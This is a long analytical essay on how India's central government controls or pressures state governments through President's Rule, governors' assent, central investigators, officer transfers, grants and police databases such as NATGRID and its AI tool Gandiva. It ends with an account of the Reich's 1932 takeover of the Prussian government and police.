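The Supreme Court's orders returned the chief ministers of Arunachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand to office without deciding that the centre had misused Article 356, though many accounts say the court struck down both proclamations. President's Rule in Arunachal Pradesh had ended almost five months before the ruling, and the orders that DeshGujarat and The Hindu list concern the governor and the assembly. Gulf Times' *SC restores Congress govt in Arunachal* nevertheless reported that the court had "quashed President's Rule" there, and IBTimes UK's *India's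 top court revokes president's rule in Arunachal Pradesh* made the same claim. In Uttarakhand, only the High Court struck down the proclamation. The Supreme Court wrote in *Union of India v. Sh. Harish Chandra Singh Rawat and anr* (2016) that the question of whether the proclamation was justified "will remain alive".

Opposition members also objected to the Uttarakhand proclamation when it came before the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 25 April (Rajya Sabha 2016). The proclamation needed approval from both houses by late May, and the BJP and its allies were well short of a majority in the Rajya Sabha. Even without the court-ordered vote, the centre might have had to end President's Rule in the state a few weeks later.

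### Jammu and Kashmir, 2018–2024

The BJP was the junior partner in Jammu and Kashmir's government until 19 June 2018, when it withdrew and the chief minister, Mehbooba Mufti, resigned. At the time, the state had its own constitution, which put the governor in charge for the first six months, before Article 356 applied.

On 21 November Mufti announced that her party would form a government with two others, and claimed 56 of the 87 seats. The governor dissolved the assembly that evening. He cited reports of vote-buying and doubted that parties with opposed ideologies could govern together. The governor of Bihar had made a similar accusation in 2005, and the Supreme Court had found it insufficient to justify dissolving the assembly there. When a legislator challenged the dissolution of the Jammu and Kashmir assembly, the court declined to interfere.

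President's Rule began in Jammu and Kashmir on 19 December 2018. In August 2019, while it was still in force, the Modi government ended the state's special autonomy under Article 370 of the constitution and introduced a bill to divide the state into the union territories of Ladakh and Jammu and Kashmir. Before Parliament can break up a state, the President must ask the state legislature for its views, although Parliament does not have to follow them. Parliament was exercising the legislature's powers under President's Rule, so it gave the state's views on its own bill. The governor gave the state government's agreement to the change in autonomy.

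The BJP and its allies still lacked a majority in the upper house, but the bill passed there by 125 votes to 61 because several regional parties supported it. The regional politicians in that house did not protect the state, and many of them had no interest in defending its special status.

The division took effect on 31 October 2019. On 11 December 2023, five Supreme Court judges upheld the end of the state's autonomy. They did not review the proclamation of President's Rule. The challengers had not contested it until after the changes of August 2019, and since it had ended, the judges thought a ruling would bring no practical relief. They rejected the argument that the centre may not take irreversible steps while running a state. They held that its actions must have a reasonable connection with the purpose of the proclamation, and that a challenger must produce some evidence of bad faith.

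This left states with weaker protection than *Bommai*'s limits on dissolution had seemed to promise. In Jammu and Kashmir, the centre got Parliament's approval for President's Rule and then made a much larger change than dissolving an assembly.

The court upheld the separation of Ladakh. It did not decide whether Parliament could turn the rest of the state into a union territory, because the Union's lawyer had promised that Jammu and Kashmir would become a state again. The judges set no date for restoring statehood but ordered elections by the end of September 2024. Voters elected an assembly that autumn, more than six years after the last elected government fell, and Omar Abdullah of the National Conference became chief minister. His government does not control the police or public order. The law that divided the state left those powers to the lieutenant governor, whom the Union appoints.

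### Maharashtra and Manipur

In Maharashtra's October 2019 election, the BJP won 105 of 288 seats. Its ally Shiv Sena, which won 56, left the alliance and began talks with the Nationalist Congress Party (54 seats) and Congress (44). The governor invited the Nationalist Congress Party to form a government, but when it asked for more time he recommended President's Rule, which began on 12 November. Early on 23 November the centre lifted President's Rule, and within hours the governor swore in a BJP chief minister. The Supreme Court ordered a floor test for 27 November. The chief minister resigned before the test, and the other three parties formed a government.

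The judges could act within days because a vote of the assembly would show who had a majority, and they did not need to decide whether the takeover had been lawful. In Bihar, a judgment on the centre's reasons had taken months. In Jharkhand in 2005, where two rivals both claimed a majority, judges had also ordered the floor test to be held sooner and given detailed instructions for recording it, as PRS Legislative Research notes.

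In Manipur the BJP-led centre took over a state that the BJP itself governed. Fighting between the Meitei and Kuki-Zo communities had killed more than 250 people since May 2023, and the BJP chief minister, N. Biren Singh, resigned on 9 February 2025 ahead of a likely no-confidence vote. The BJP had enough assembly members to govern but could not agree on a successor. On 13 February the centre imposed President's Rule and suspended the assembly.

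The Union government lifted President's Rule in Manipur in early February 2026, and the BJP returned to office under a new chief minister, Yumnam Khemchand Singh, without a new assembly election. The proclamation had about ten days left before the one-year limit that applies outside a national emergency. No court had to enforce that limit, although the BJP may have had its own reasons for returning to office.

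Events in West Bengal in May 2026 looked similar but did not involve Article 356. The chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, refused to resign after losing an election to the BJP. The governor dissolved the assembly under Article 174, which covers the assembly's ordinary sessions and term, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Governor dissolves West Bengal govt after Mamata refused to resign* (2026). NDTV's *Governor Dissolves Bengal Assembly After Mamata Banerjee Refuses To Resign* (2026) reported that the assembly's five-year term was due to end that night. The new government took office two days later.

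### Did the ruling or coalition politics reduce dismissals?

Hostile dismissals became rarer after the mid-1990s, either because *Bommai* made them legally risky or because national governments depended on regional parties and often lacked control of the Rajya Sabha.

Bihar in 1999 is the best evidence for the political explanation. After a massacre of low-caste villagers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee's BJP-led government dismissed the chief minister, Rabri Devi, on 12 February. The Lok Sabha, the lower house, approved the proclamation, but the government lacked the votes in the Rajya Sabha, where Congress refused to support it. The government withdrew the proclamation on 8 March, and Devi returned to office without a court ruling. She had been out of power for 24 days, far less time than Bommai or Kumar had to wait for a ruling.

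Presidents also slowed the central government's use of President's Rule. The constitution lets the President return advice to the cabinet once, but he must follow it if the cabinet repeats it, as a cabinet with a secure majority could do. In October 1997 President K.R. Narayanan returned a recommendation to dismiss the BJP government of Uttar Pradesh, and in September 1998 he returned one to dismiss Devi's government in Bihar. Both cabinets dropped the proposals, although Vajpayee's revived the one for Bihar five months later.

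The Uttar Pradesh case also shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The chief minister there had just won a confidence vote, the test *Bommai* had prescribed, so the ruling gave Narayanan a good reason to object. Presidents did not always ask the cabinet to reconsider, and Kalam approved the Bihar dissolution from Moscow without doing so. Critics later read the Supreme Court's judgment as a mild rebuke to him. A post on Law and Other Things, a legal blog, replied that he could not have known that the court would find the cabinet's evidence inadequate.

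Regional parties could also resist dismissals from inside the national government. *An Analysis of Article 356 in Coalition Era of Indian Politics*, by Khuntia and Narasaiah, describes the Telugu Desam Party, the Akali Dal and the DMK, each based in a single state, as successful opponents of central rule in states such as Bihar, West Bengal and Tamil Nadu. The paper cites an average of 3.1 uses of Article 356 a year between 1967 and 1989, and 1.5 between 1989 and 2008.

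However, the average for 1989–2008 hides a sharp change within the period. The centre imposed President's Rule 16 times from 1990 to 1993, or four times a year, although all three prime ministers of those years led governments without a secure majority. Coalition or minority government alone therefore did not reduce dismissals.

Regional parties became powerful in national government after the 1996 election, so Narasimha Rao's premiership helps to separate their effect from that of the *Bommai* ruling. He imposed President's Rule at least nine times in the 33 months before the ruling and twice in the 26 months after it, and neither of the later two was a hostile dismissal. The comparison exaggerates the ruling's effect, because four of the earlier cases came in a single month, after the demolition of the Babri Masjid. But the drop followed the ruling and came two years too early to be explained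 by the rise of regional parties.

### What happened after 2014

The 2014 election made it possible to test both explanations, because the BJP became the first party in thirty years to win a lower-house majority on its own. If coalition partners had been restraining the centre, dismissals should have risen after 2014, risen further after 2019, as the government found it easier to win votes in the Rajya Sabha, and fallen after 2024, when the BJP lost its majority and again needed regional partners. If the ruling was the restraint, dismissals should have remained rare throughout.

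Modi has used President's Rule less often than Manmohan Singh, who led coalitions, although Modi has been in office longer. His government made its two clearest attempts to remove opposition governments within nine weeks of each other in early 2016, when the upper house was still hostile. After the Supreme Court put both chief ministers back in office, the centre did not try again in a state, even when Parliament became easier to manage. This fits the legal explanation better, though two attempts are too few to judge with confidence.

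Sharma combines the explanations, arguing that coalition politics gave judges the confidence to limit Article 356 and that these older limits are the main reason Modi has used it only modestly. He also thinks the limits have been weakening quickly since 2014. Jammu and Kashmir supports him, since the court let the most far-reaching use of President's Rule in decades stand without examining the proclamation.

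Voters may also restrain the centre. Khuntia and Narasaiah point out that the BJP is still trying to win support in many states and could lose it by dismissing a popular local government. They add that its contested takeovers have mainly hit states led by Congress, its national rival, rather than states led by regional parties. One would expect this from a government that does not need regional parties yet but might later.

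Under Modi the BJP has also needed Article 356 less. A floor test protects a chief minister who has a majority, but it cannot stop legislators from changing sides. In Arunachal Pradesh, Tuki lost office three days after winning in the Supreme Court, and within six months the BJP governed the state without President's Rule.

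## India: how the centre constrains states it has not dismissed

Without dismissing a state government, the Union government can hold up its laws, investigate its ministers, call its senior officials to Delhi and withhold money from it. None of these steps needs the proclamation and parliamentary vote that Article 356 requires.

### Governors and state bills

A state assembly's bill becomes law only when the governor assents. Article 200 of the constitution also lets the governor return the bill with comments, or reserve it for the President, which hands the decision to the Union cabinet. If the assembly passes a returned bill again, the governor may not withhold assent. The article sets no deadline, so a governor could stop a bill by doing nothing.

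Twelve bills in Tamil Nadu waited in this way between January 2020 and April 2023, according to Business Standard's *Tamil Nadu Assembly sits for the lowest for a full-term Assembly* (2026). Most of them moved powers over universities from the governor to the elected government. When the state went to the Supreme Court, it also complained that the governor had not signed files on corruption prosecutions and the early release of prisoners, according to India Today NE's *Tamil Nadu government moves SC against Governor over delay in clearing bills*. In November 2023 the governor, R.N. Ravi, withheld assent from ten bills and reserved the other two. The assembly passed the ten again that month, and he reserved those as well.

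On 8 April 2025 two Supreme Court judges ruled for the state. They gave governors three months to withhold assent or reserve a bill for the President against the state ministers' advice, and one month to sign a bill that the assembly had passed again, as Deccan Herald explained. They also set time limits for the President. The judges treated the ten bills as having received assent, using the court's power under Article 142 to do "complete justice" in a case.

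The Union government responded in May 2025 by having the President put fourteen questions to the Supreme Court. Her reference argued that decisions on assent involve federalism, uniform laws and national security, and that assent by court order was "alien to the constitutional scheme". Opposition-run states, including Tamil Nadu, Kerala and West Bengal, called the reference an appeal in disguise. Lawyers for BJP-led states such as Uttar Pradesh and Maharashtra supported the Union.

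On 20 November 2025, five judges of the Supreme Court of India issued an advisory opinion, *In Re* (2025). They held that governors can choose whether to assent to a bill, return it or reserve it for the President without following the state ministers' advice, and that courts cannot review the choice. They also held that courts cannot set general deadlines for governors or the President, or treat an unsigned bill as signed. Supreme Court Observer notes that the opinion described the April judgment's findings on Article 200 as erroneous.

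The states kept one remedy, which applies when a governor's inaction is "prolonged, unexplained, and indefinite". A court can then order the governor to decide within a reasonable time, but cannot dictate the decision, and would first consider how complex and urgent the bill is. The judges also held that a governor who withholds assent must return the bill to the assembly, so a governor cannot block a bill outright. But a governor can still reserve it for the President, who has no deadline and whose decision courts cannot review either. A state that wins its case against a slow governor may therefore still see the bill go to the Union cabinet.

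Governors let most bills through. In January 2026 the governor of Kerala, Rajendra Arlekar, was still holding 14 of the 158 bills that the assembly had passed since 2021, according to Onmanorama's *Speaker Shamseer laments Governor Arlekar's non-assent to Bills passed by Assembly* (2026). Five of them would have strengthened the state government's control of universities at the governor's expense. By September Arlekar was also governor of Tamil Nadu, where he signed 12 of 13 bills from one session, as The New Indian Express' *12 Bills passed in House get Governor's assent* reported. The other bill also concerned universities.

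The Supreme Court requires states to choose their police chiefs from a shortlist drawn up by the Union Public Service Commission, the national recruitment body. In 2023 Punjab's assembly passed a bill to have the state's own committee draw up the list, but the governor reserved the bill. In September 2026 the court closed the state's challenge to the reservation of this bill and another, according to Shrivastava's *Supreme Court Closes Punjab's Plea Against Governor Reserving Two Bills* (2026).

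A governor can delay a bill until the government that wanted it has lost power. Chhattisgarh's Congress government went to court over bills that its governor had held up between 2018 and 2023. The BJP then won the state, and in July 2026 the state's lawyer told the High Court that the state wanted to withdraw the case, according to ETV Bharat's *Chhattisgarh HC Hears Petitions On Governor Withholding Bills Passed By Assembly* (2026).

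### Investigators from Delhi

The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) is the Union's main agency for investigating corruption and serious crime. It takes its powers from the Delhi Special Police Establishment Act of 1946, which requires a state's consent before the CBI can work there. Most states used to give a general consent in advance. By 2024 about ten had withdrawn it, most of them run by the BJP's opponents, so the CBI had to ask them for permission case by case.

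Withdrawing consent to CBI investigations gives states a real but incomplete check on the centre. The CBI can continue cases it opened before a state withdrew consent, and the Supreme Court and the High Courts can order it to investigate without consent. West Bengal withdrew its consent in 2018 and later sued the Union because the CBI kept registering cases. In July 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the Union's argument that the Court could not hear the suit.

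The Enforcement Directorate, part of the Union finance ministry, investigates money laundering under a national act of 2002 and does not need the state's consent. It has to point to an underlying crime, such as fraud or bribery, that a police force or another agency has already registered, but this can be an old case or one opened by the CBI. Bail is hard to get because the judge must first find reasonable grounds to believe that the accused is not guilty. The Supreme Court upheld these rules in 2022.

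The Enforcement Directorate arrested two opposition chief ministers in early 2024, one before the general election campaign and one during it. Hemant Soren of Jharkhand resigned on 31 January, hours before his arrest in a case about land, and a party colleague replaced him. The High Court gave him bail in June, finding reason to believe he was not guilty. He returned to office in July and won the state election that November.

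Arvind Kejriwal, Delhi's chief minister, was arrested on 21 March 2024 over the city's alcohol licensing policy. He refused to resign and remained chief minister while in jail. The Supreme Court released him for three weeks to campaign. In June, while he was back in custody, the CBI also arrested him. It did not need the Delhi government's consent because Delhi is a union territory. Kejriwal left jail in September, resigned days later, and lost the February 2025 election to the BJP.

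The Union government argues that central investigators are needed because state police will not pursue the politicians who command them. Opposition states reply that the agencies choose their targets by party. In 2022 The Indian Express counted 121 prominent politicians whom the Enforcement Directorate had investigated or acted against since 2014, and 115 of them were from the opposition. A politician's party clearly affects the risk of becoming a target, though the count does not show that the cases were baseless.

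### The bill to remove detained ministers

The Constitution (130th Amendment) Bill, introduced in August 2025, would greatly increase the political effect of an arrest. It covers any minister held for 30 consecutive days on a charge that carries five or more years in prison, even without a conviction. The Indian Express' *House panel may adopt bill to remove PM, ministers on detention* (2026) explains that the governor would remove a state minister on the chief minister's advice, or the minister would lose office automatically on the 31st day. Kejriwal, who spent more than 30 days in jail before the Supreme Court first released him, would have lost his post. Prabhasakshi's *Kejriwal जैसा उदाहरण दोबारा ना बने* (2026) presented the bill as a way to prevent another case like his.

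The bill also applies to the prime minister, but the CBI and the Enforcement Directorate answer to the prime minister's government. State police could in theory arrest a prime minister, though every central force would oppose them.

The Union government says it wants to keep criminals out of politics and stop leaders from running governments from jail. Ruling-party members of the parliamentary committee on the bill added that 30 days leaves time to seek bail at least three times. That is weak reassurance in money-laundering cases, since Soren waited almost five months for bail under the money-laundering act. Opposition parties call the bill a tool for destabilising their state governments, and most of them boycotted the committee.

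In July 2026 the committee's draft report proposed suspending detained ministers instead of removing them. The suspension would end if a court acquitted the minister or the prosecution stalled, according to Business Standard's *House panel backs suspension, not removal, of PM, CMs*. On 17 July members put off adopting the report while they were still voting on its recommendations, and some BJP members had voted against parts of it, according to The Pioneer's *CM removal Bill hits a pause* (2026). The bill is still in committee. The new deadline is the first day of the last week of Parliament's winter session, according to Mishra's *JPC examining bill to remove PM, CMs gets extension* (2026), and the session runs from 21 to 30 December 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Venugopal Attacks Modi Govt Over Short Winter Session of Parliament* (2026).

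The 130th Constitutional Amendment Bill would then need the support of two-thirds of the members voting in each house. The ruling alliance did not have those numbers in July, according to Deccan Herald's *JPC to submit report on 130th Constitutional Amendment Bill by July 17*. In April, a different amendment, to enlarge the legislatures and redraw constituencies, failed with 298 votes for and 230 against, short of the 352 it needed, according to Republic World's *Special Parliament Session LIVE*.

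That obstacle now looks smaller. On 1 and 3 December both houses passed a revised version of the amendment that had failed in April. During the debate a Congress member, Gaurav Gogoi, alleged that the centre was using pressure from the Enforcement Directorate to get the amendment through, according to Outlook India's *Amit Shah Pushes Delimitation Agenda As Key Bills Tabled In Parliament*. An allegation made in a heated debate is weak evidence, but if he was right, an agency that the centre uses against state politicians also helps it to change the constitution.

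### Officials who serve two governments

Most of the officials who run a state's districts and command its police belong to the Indian Administrative Service and the Indian Police Service. The Union recruits them through a national examination, appoints them and assigns each to a state, usually for their whole career. The constitution's drafters wanted a common service to hold the country together and give officers some independence from local politicians.

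| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and assignment to a state | Union |
| Posting and transfer within the state | State |
| Promotion within the state | State, under Union rules |
| Transfer to a central post | Normally both; if they disagree, the Union's decision prevails |
| Suspension and minor penalties | State, for officers serving under it |
| Dismissal | Union |

A state can move an unwelcome police chief to an obscure office within a day but cannot dismiss him. The Union can formally take an officer from a state that wants to keep him, but in practice it needs the state to release him.

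In December 2020 a crowd in West Bengal threw stones at the convoy of J.P. Nadda, then the BJP's president. The Union home ministry ordered three police officers who had been responsible for security in the area to take up central posts. Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister, refused to let them go. The ministry repeated the order, citing the rule that the centre's view prevails when it disagrees with a state. Banerjee called this a misuse of the rule and kept the officers.

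The Union tried again in May 2021, after Banerjee left a meeting with Modi about cyclone damage. It ordered the state's most senior official, Alapan Bandyopadhyay, to report to Delhi on 31 May. He had been due to retire that day, but the Union had agreed to extend his service. He gave up the extension and retired, so the state lost the head of its civil service, but he became Banerjee's adviser. The Union then began disciplinary proceedings against him.

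In January 2022 the Union proposed changing the rules so that it could move officers without a state's agreement, saying that states were sending too few officers to Delhi. Opposition chief ministers objected that officers would fear the centre more than the ministers they worked for. The proposal suggests that the existing rule had not given the Union reliable control.

The census is another test of whom these officers obey. State governments must republish the Union's census notice in their own gazettes, and by January 2026 every state except West Bengal had done so (Harikishan Sharma 2026, *New front in Centre vs Mamata tussle*). After the BJP won there in May, the new chief minister, Suvendu Adhikari, accused the previous chief secretary of stalling the work "while awaiting political clearance" (Dutta 2026, *Bengal Begins Full Preparations For Census 2027*). Adhikari had a political motive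 for blaming his predecessors, but if he is right, an official whom the Union had recruited and only the Union could dismiss held up a national census on behalf of state ministers.

### Money from the centre

State governments together receive roughly two-fifths of their revenue from the Union. The share ranges from about three-quarters in Bihar, one of the poorest states, to less than a quarter in some of the richer ones. The Union cannot easily use most of this money to put pressure on a state. A commission that the President appoints every five years recommends what share of the national tax pool goes to the states, currently 41%, and a formula divides that share among them.

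The centre has more discretion over grants for national schemes, which carry conditions. Tamil Nadu refused to join a school programme tied to the centre's education policy because it objected to the policy's rules on teaching languages. The centre then withheld about 21.5 billion rupees of other school funding for 2024–25. Kerala had also refused, but signed up in October 2025 to get its money released. A week later, the state put the agreement on hold after a partner in its ruling coalition objected.

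In 2022 the central government stopped paying West Bengal for a rural employment scheme, saying that local officials had misused the money. The state replied that the central government was punishing poor workers for their votes. In 2025 the Calcutta High Court ordered the scheme to resume, and the Supreme Court let that order stand, but by then workers had gone without the scheme for more than three years.

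The Union argues in these disputes that a government which pays for a scheme may set conditions on it and stop fraud. The states answer that much of the money comes from taxes their own residents pay. These conditions affect schools and welfare more than policing, since states pay most of their police costs. The centre's budget for 2026–27 includes 40.6 billion rupees for modernising police forces, according to PRS Legislative Research. It gives the Intelligence Bureau, the Union's domestic intelligence agency, 67.8 billion rupees, 63% more than the year before.

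### What state police send to central databases

The Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS) links India's police stations. When someone reports a serious offence, a station officer enters a first information report, the document that opens a police case. The officer later adds records of arrests, charges and court results. A data centre in the state receives the entries and copies them to the National Data Centre, where the National Crime Records Bureau, an office of the Union home ministry, can search records from the whole country.

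By 1 February 2026 all 17,798 stations had the software and every state was copying data to the centre, according to a table from the Press Information Bureau, the Union government's press office. A footnote marks West Bengal's data as "partly shared". The home ministry and the bureau also score the states each month on the quality and timeliness of their data, according to Millennium Post's *Delhi Police continues to top chart on ‘Pragati Dashboard’ in crime tracking*. ThePrint reports that states earn marks partly by copying records to the national centre.

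West Bengal's footnote is the best evidence that a state can hold data back. The table shows 252,788 digital reports from the state in 2025, against 610,165 from Kerala, which has about a third as many people. Part of that gap may come from West Bengal's police registering fewer crimes. The Telegraph's *Register crimes, don't stifle, share information with Centre* reported that, after the change of government, Adhikari told officers to send crime data to the home ministry, saying that the state had not done so for several years. In October 2026 the state also joined Cri-MAC, a national portal for alerts about crimes that cross state borders, which Banerjee's government had stayed out of, according to *মমতা জমানায় যোগ দেয়নি* (2026) in the Bengali newspaper Bartaman Patrika.

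A senior police officer told The Telegraph of common allegations that Banerjee's government held the data back because it wanted the state to look free of crime, so it does not seem to have acted on principle. The state withheld the data without penalty until voters replaced the government.

### AI on the national intelligence grid

NATGRID, the National Intelligence Grid, lets investigators search many databases at once. The home ministry runs it, and it serves 11 central agencies and all state police forces, according to ThePrint's *NATGRID asks states to use its database to control criminal activities*. Organiser, a weekly close to the RSS, reports in *NATGRID* (2026) that the grid combines more than 20 data sources from 21 public and private organisations and connects them to CCTNS.

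An AI tool called Gandiva now analyses the data NATGRID collects. The Sunday Guardian, citing officials, reports that it can work across several datasets. Shankar IAS Parliament, a coaching service for civil service candidates, says Gandiva can recognise faces and decide whether records in different databases refer to the same person. It also says the Union has linked NATGRID to the National Population Register, which has details of 1.19 billion residents. The Sunday Guardian also describes a terrorism database at the National Investigation Agency, the Union's counter-terrorism police, and an organised-crime database that the Union is building on NATGRID.

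Organiser, a sympathetic weekly, claims that the system shortens searches that used to take weeks or months. Officials and the weekly have reason to praise the software, and they give no error rates. They describe it as matching names, faces and phone numbers across state records. That work used to require officers in each state to answer requests, and those officers could be slow or refuse.

The Union justifies the databases by pointing to criminals and terrorists who cross state borders, and NATGRID dates from the aftermath of the 2008 Mumbai attacks. State governments have objected more strongly to central police powers than to central databases. In 2012 several chief ministers, including Modi, who then led Gujarat, opposed a National Counter Terrorism Centre with the power to search and arrest in the states. They argued that policing belonged to the states, and the counter-terrorism centre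 never opened. NATGRID went ahead because it makes no arrests.

A state could stop sending new records to CCTNS, as West Bengal partly did, because the constitution gives policing to the states and they joined the Union-funded programme by agreement. The Union might respond with a formal direction, and a state government that disobeyed it would risk dismissal under Article 356. The Union has a firmer legal basis for collecting fingerprints and other body measurements, because a 2022 act requires the National Crime Records Bureau to collect them from the states and lets it keep them for 75 years.

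A state that withdrew would not recover the records already in the National Data Centre. Whether withdrawal succeeded would not necessarily depend on NATGRID's cooperation, because NATGRID gets the police records through a 2020 agreement with the bureau, according to Civilsdaily, another coaching service. Both NATGRID and the bureau belong to the Union home ministry. To keep its records away from Gandiva, a state would have to stop them before they reached the bureau, and its own police would probably lose access to other states' records.

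The centre still has to ask the states for records it has not copied. Bartaman Patrika reported that in September 2026 the centre asked them for figures on births and on land and house ownership, broken down by religion, and that opposition parties accused it of ignoring the constitution. State and local offices keep these records, so a state government can refuse.

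## Prussia, 1932–33: the takeover of a state government and its police

West Bengal's government could withhold crime records from Delhi because the police who kept them answered to a state minister. In July 1932 the German state of Prussia had much stronger means of defying its national government, including the largest police force in the country. The national government still took over the state and its police in one day, and the police did not fight.

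In 1932 Germany was the Weimar Republic, a federation whose national government Germans called the Reich. Its chancellors had relied on the president's emergency decrees since 1930 because parliament could rarely agree on laws.

### Prussia and its caretaker government

Prussia had 38 million of Germany's 62 million people in the 1925 census, or about three-fifths. Messer (1988), in *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten betreffend die Wiederherstellung der öffentlichen Sicherheit und Ordnung*, a legal study of the takeover, puts Prussia's share of both area and population at about two-thirds. The Reich had almost no police of its own and left the enforcement of most national laws to the Länder. Messer concludes that the Reich could govern Germany only with the cooperation of Prussia's officials.

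Carl Severing, Prussia's Social Democratic interior minister, controlled 90,000 police officers, according to *Coup d'Etat*, a newspaper report from the time. The Treaty of Versailles limited the national army to 100,000 men, who were spread across the country. In Berlin, where both governments sat, Prussia had about 16,500 uniformed police and the army had few troops.

Severing's position was weaker politically. A coalition of Social Democrats, the Catholic Centre Party and liberals had governed Prussia since 1920, but it lost its majority in the state election of 24 April 1932. The Nazis won 162 of the 423 seats and the Communists 57, so no majority was possible without one of them. The Nazis negotiated with the Centre Party but demanded almost complete control of the new cabinet, and the talks failed.

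Anticipating this result, the outgoing majority had changed parliament's rules twelve days before the election so that a new minister-president, the head of the state government, needed an absolute majority. Until then a simple majority had been enough in the second round of voting. The minister-president, Otto Braun, and his cabinet therefore stayed on as caretakers, which was legal but left them with a weak claim to speak for the voters. They also had to pass the state budget by decree, using powers that came from the national president, so they depended for their survival on the national executive they might have to resist.

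Bavaria, Saxony and several other Länder also had caretaker governments, and the Reich left them alone.

### Papen's plan

Franz von Papen, a conservative with hardly any support in parliament, became chancellor in June 1932. He soon lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, hoping the Nazis would tolerate his government in return. Street fighting grew worse. The Reich later counted 461 clashes and 82 deaths between 1 June and 20 July.

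Papen's cabinet had decided on the takeover by 11 July and chose the date and hour the next day. President Paul von Hindenburg signed the decrees on 14 July, leaving the date blank. On 17 July a Nazi march through Altona, a working-class Prussian town next to Hamburg, ended in a gun battle that killed more than a dozen people. The Reich government took the violence as evidence that Prussia could not keep order. This may have helped Papen to justify the takeover, but his cabinet had already decided on it.

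Messer largely follows the constitutional historian Ernst Rudolf Huber, who presented the takeover as the state defending itself. On this account, Papen wanted to replace a paralysed government, stop the Nazi politician Hermann Göring from becoming minister-president of Prussia, and reunite the Reich and Prussia under one leadership, as under the monarchy. Arnold Brecht, the official who represented Prussia in court, argued that Papen had provoked much of the violence by lifting the SA ban and had worked with the Nazis to remove Braun's government. Papen may well have wanted to keep the Nazis from ruling Prussia alone, but he removed the ministers most determined to oppose them.

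### 20 July 1932

At 10 a.m. Papen received Severing, the finance minister Otto Klepper, and Heinrich Hirtsiefer, who was standing in while Braun was ill. He told them that Hindenburg had issued a decree under Article 48, the president's emergency power. In Tschentscher's translation, *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order*, the decree made the chancellor "Commissioner for the State of Prussia" and let him dismiss its ministers and appoint others to run their ministries. Papen dismissed Braun and Severing and gave the interior ministry, with command of the police, to Franz Bracht, the mayor of Essen.

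According to *Braun und Severing abgesetzt*, a report on the day's events in the local newspaper Wochenblatt für Annaburg, Severing doubted that the decree was constitutional and refused to hand over his office. Papen replied that the State Court, which settled disputes between the Reich and the Länder, could examine the question, but that the decree was valid in the meantime. Severing said he would yield only to force.

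A second decree then put Berlin and the surrounding province of Brandenburg under a military state of emergency. General Gerd von Rundstedt took over executive power there, including direct command of all uniformed police. From about 11.30 a.m., Berlin police officers who obeyed Severing rather than Rundstedt risked prison under the decree.

At 11.45 a platoon with a light machine gun reinforced the guard at the Reich chancellery, and at about 12.30 soldiers closed the Prussian state ministry. Braun and his ministers, meeting in another building, decided to ask the State Court to strike down the decree and to suspend it until the judges had ruled. Bavaria's conservative minister-president, Heinrich Held, also went to the court because he thought the decree threatened every Land.

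Berlin's police chief, the Social Democrat Albert Grzesinski, wrote to Bracht and Rundstedt that he would stay in office unless they forced him out. Messer says that Grzesinski had at first accepted his dismissal, but that the city's police leaders came to hope they could use their men against the Reich. That afternoon a captain and twelve soldiers arrested Grzesinski, his deputy and the commander of the uniformed police. All three were free by evening, after signing a promise to give up their duties. Their successors had already taken command of the force without difficulty.

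The Reich cabinet met at 6 p.m., and Papen dismissed the remaining Prussian ministers, who had refused to attend a cabinet meeting under him. At 8.10 p.m. Bracht went to Severing's office with the new police chief and a police captain. Severing repeated that he would give way only to a threat of force. They made the threat, and he withdrew to his private rooms in the same building.

The takeover needed few soldiers because it replaced the people giving orders and left the rest of the police force in place. Papen's commissioners did the same with the civil service. By one historian's count, which Messer cites, they suspended or retired 105 senior officials within days, and the administration carried on without interruption under new leaders.

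### Why the ministers did not resist

The Social Democratic leadership had decided on 16 July, four days before the takeover, not to resist by force, because it feared a civil war. The army had heavier weapons than the police and was ready to use them. Nobody knew how many police officers would fight soldiers on the orders of ministers whom the president had just dismissed.

The alternative was a general strike, which had defeated the Kapp Putsch in 1920, when rebel troops occupied Berlin. Supporters of resistance in Grzesinski's circle hoped a strike would keep army reinforcements out of the city while the police held it. But in 1932 more than five million Germans were unemployed, and *Coup d'Etat* reported that union leaders considering a strike expected Nazis to take the strikers' jobs. They also feared that the government would cancel the national election due on 31 July.

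The unions therefore told their members to remain disciplined and make sure the election took place. The Nazis won 230 of the 608 seats, more than any other party.

The labour movement was also divided. The Weimar Republic's *July 1932*, a timeline on a German history website, attributes the lack of a revolt to this division and the army's resolve. The SED, East Germany's ruling party, blamed the Social Democratic ministers, claiming they had surrendered and blocked joint action proposed by the Communists. The SED was defending its Communist predecessors, who had spent years calling Social Democrats "social fascists" and had backed a 1931 referendum to bring down Braun's government. Blick, a left-wing critic, blames both parties in *Fascism in Germany* (1975) and describes their leaders' conduct in these months as a "headlong retreat".

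Historians still disagree about what resistance could have achieved. Heinrich August Winkler, a historian of the German labour movement, thought it would have ended in a bloody defeat. Karl Dietrich Bracher, whose 1955 book on the fall of the republic shaped the debate, argued that even a failed attempt would have shown that democrats were prepared to defend the state. Klepper, who had been in the room, wrote a year later that Papen had seemed unsure of himself that morning. Klepper had suggested an hour's break to plan a response, but Severing stayed in his seat, and the Reich ordered the army to move only after that. If Klepper was right, Papen had waited to see whether the Prussians would fight, but Klepper was writing in exile and had reason to distance himself from the surrender.

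The Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels wrote in his diary the next day that the "Reds" had missed their great hour. He was gloating, and his remark is weak evidence of whether the police could have won. Winkler's judgement seems the more likely to be right about an open battle with the army. It is less convincing about a refusal to take orders from Bracht. Severing did not try this, though it would have forced the Reich to find thousands of replacements.

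### The State Court's ruling

On 25 July the State Court refused to suspend the decree, because it did not want to prejudge its final decision and Prussia could not yet prove that it would suffer serious harm. The commissioners therefore kept control of the police while the judges considered the case.

The lawyer Carl Schmitt spoke for the Reich in October. In his closing statement, *Prussia contra Reich*, he called the question of who represented Prussia "highly political". The question also mattered legally, because if Papen's commissioners alone represented Prussia, nobody could have sued the Reich on its behalf. The court held that the ministers in office on 20 July could do so.

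The court ruled on 25 October, and Kemberger Zeitung's *Der Leipziger Spruch* (1932), another local newspaper report, set out the court's reasons. Article 48 gave the president two separate powers. The first allowed him to compel a Land that had failed in its duties to the Reich. The judges found that Prussia had not failed in its duties and that Severing's attacks on Papen's government had stayed within acceptable limits.

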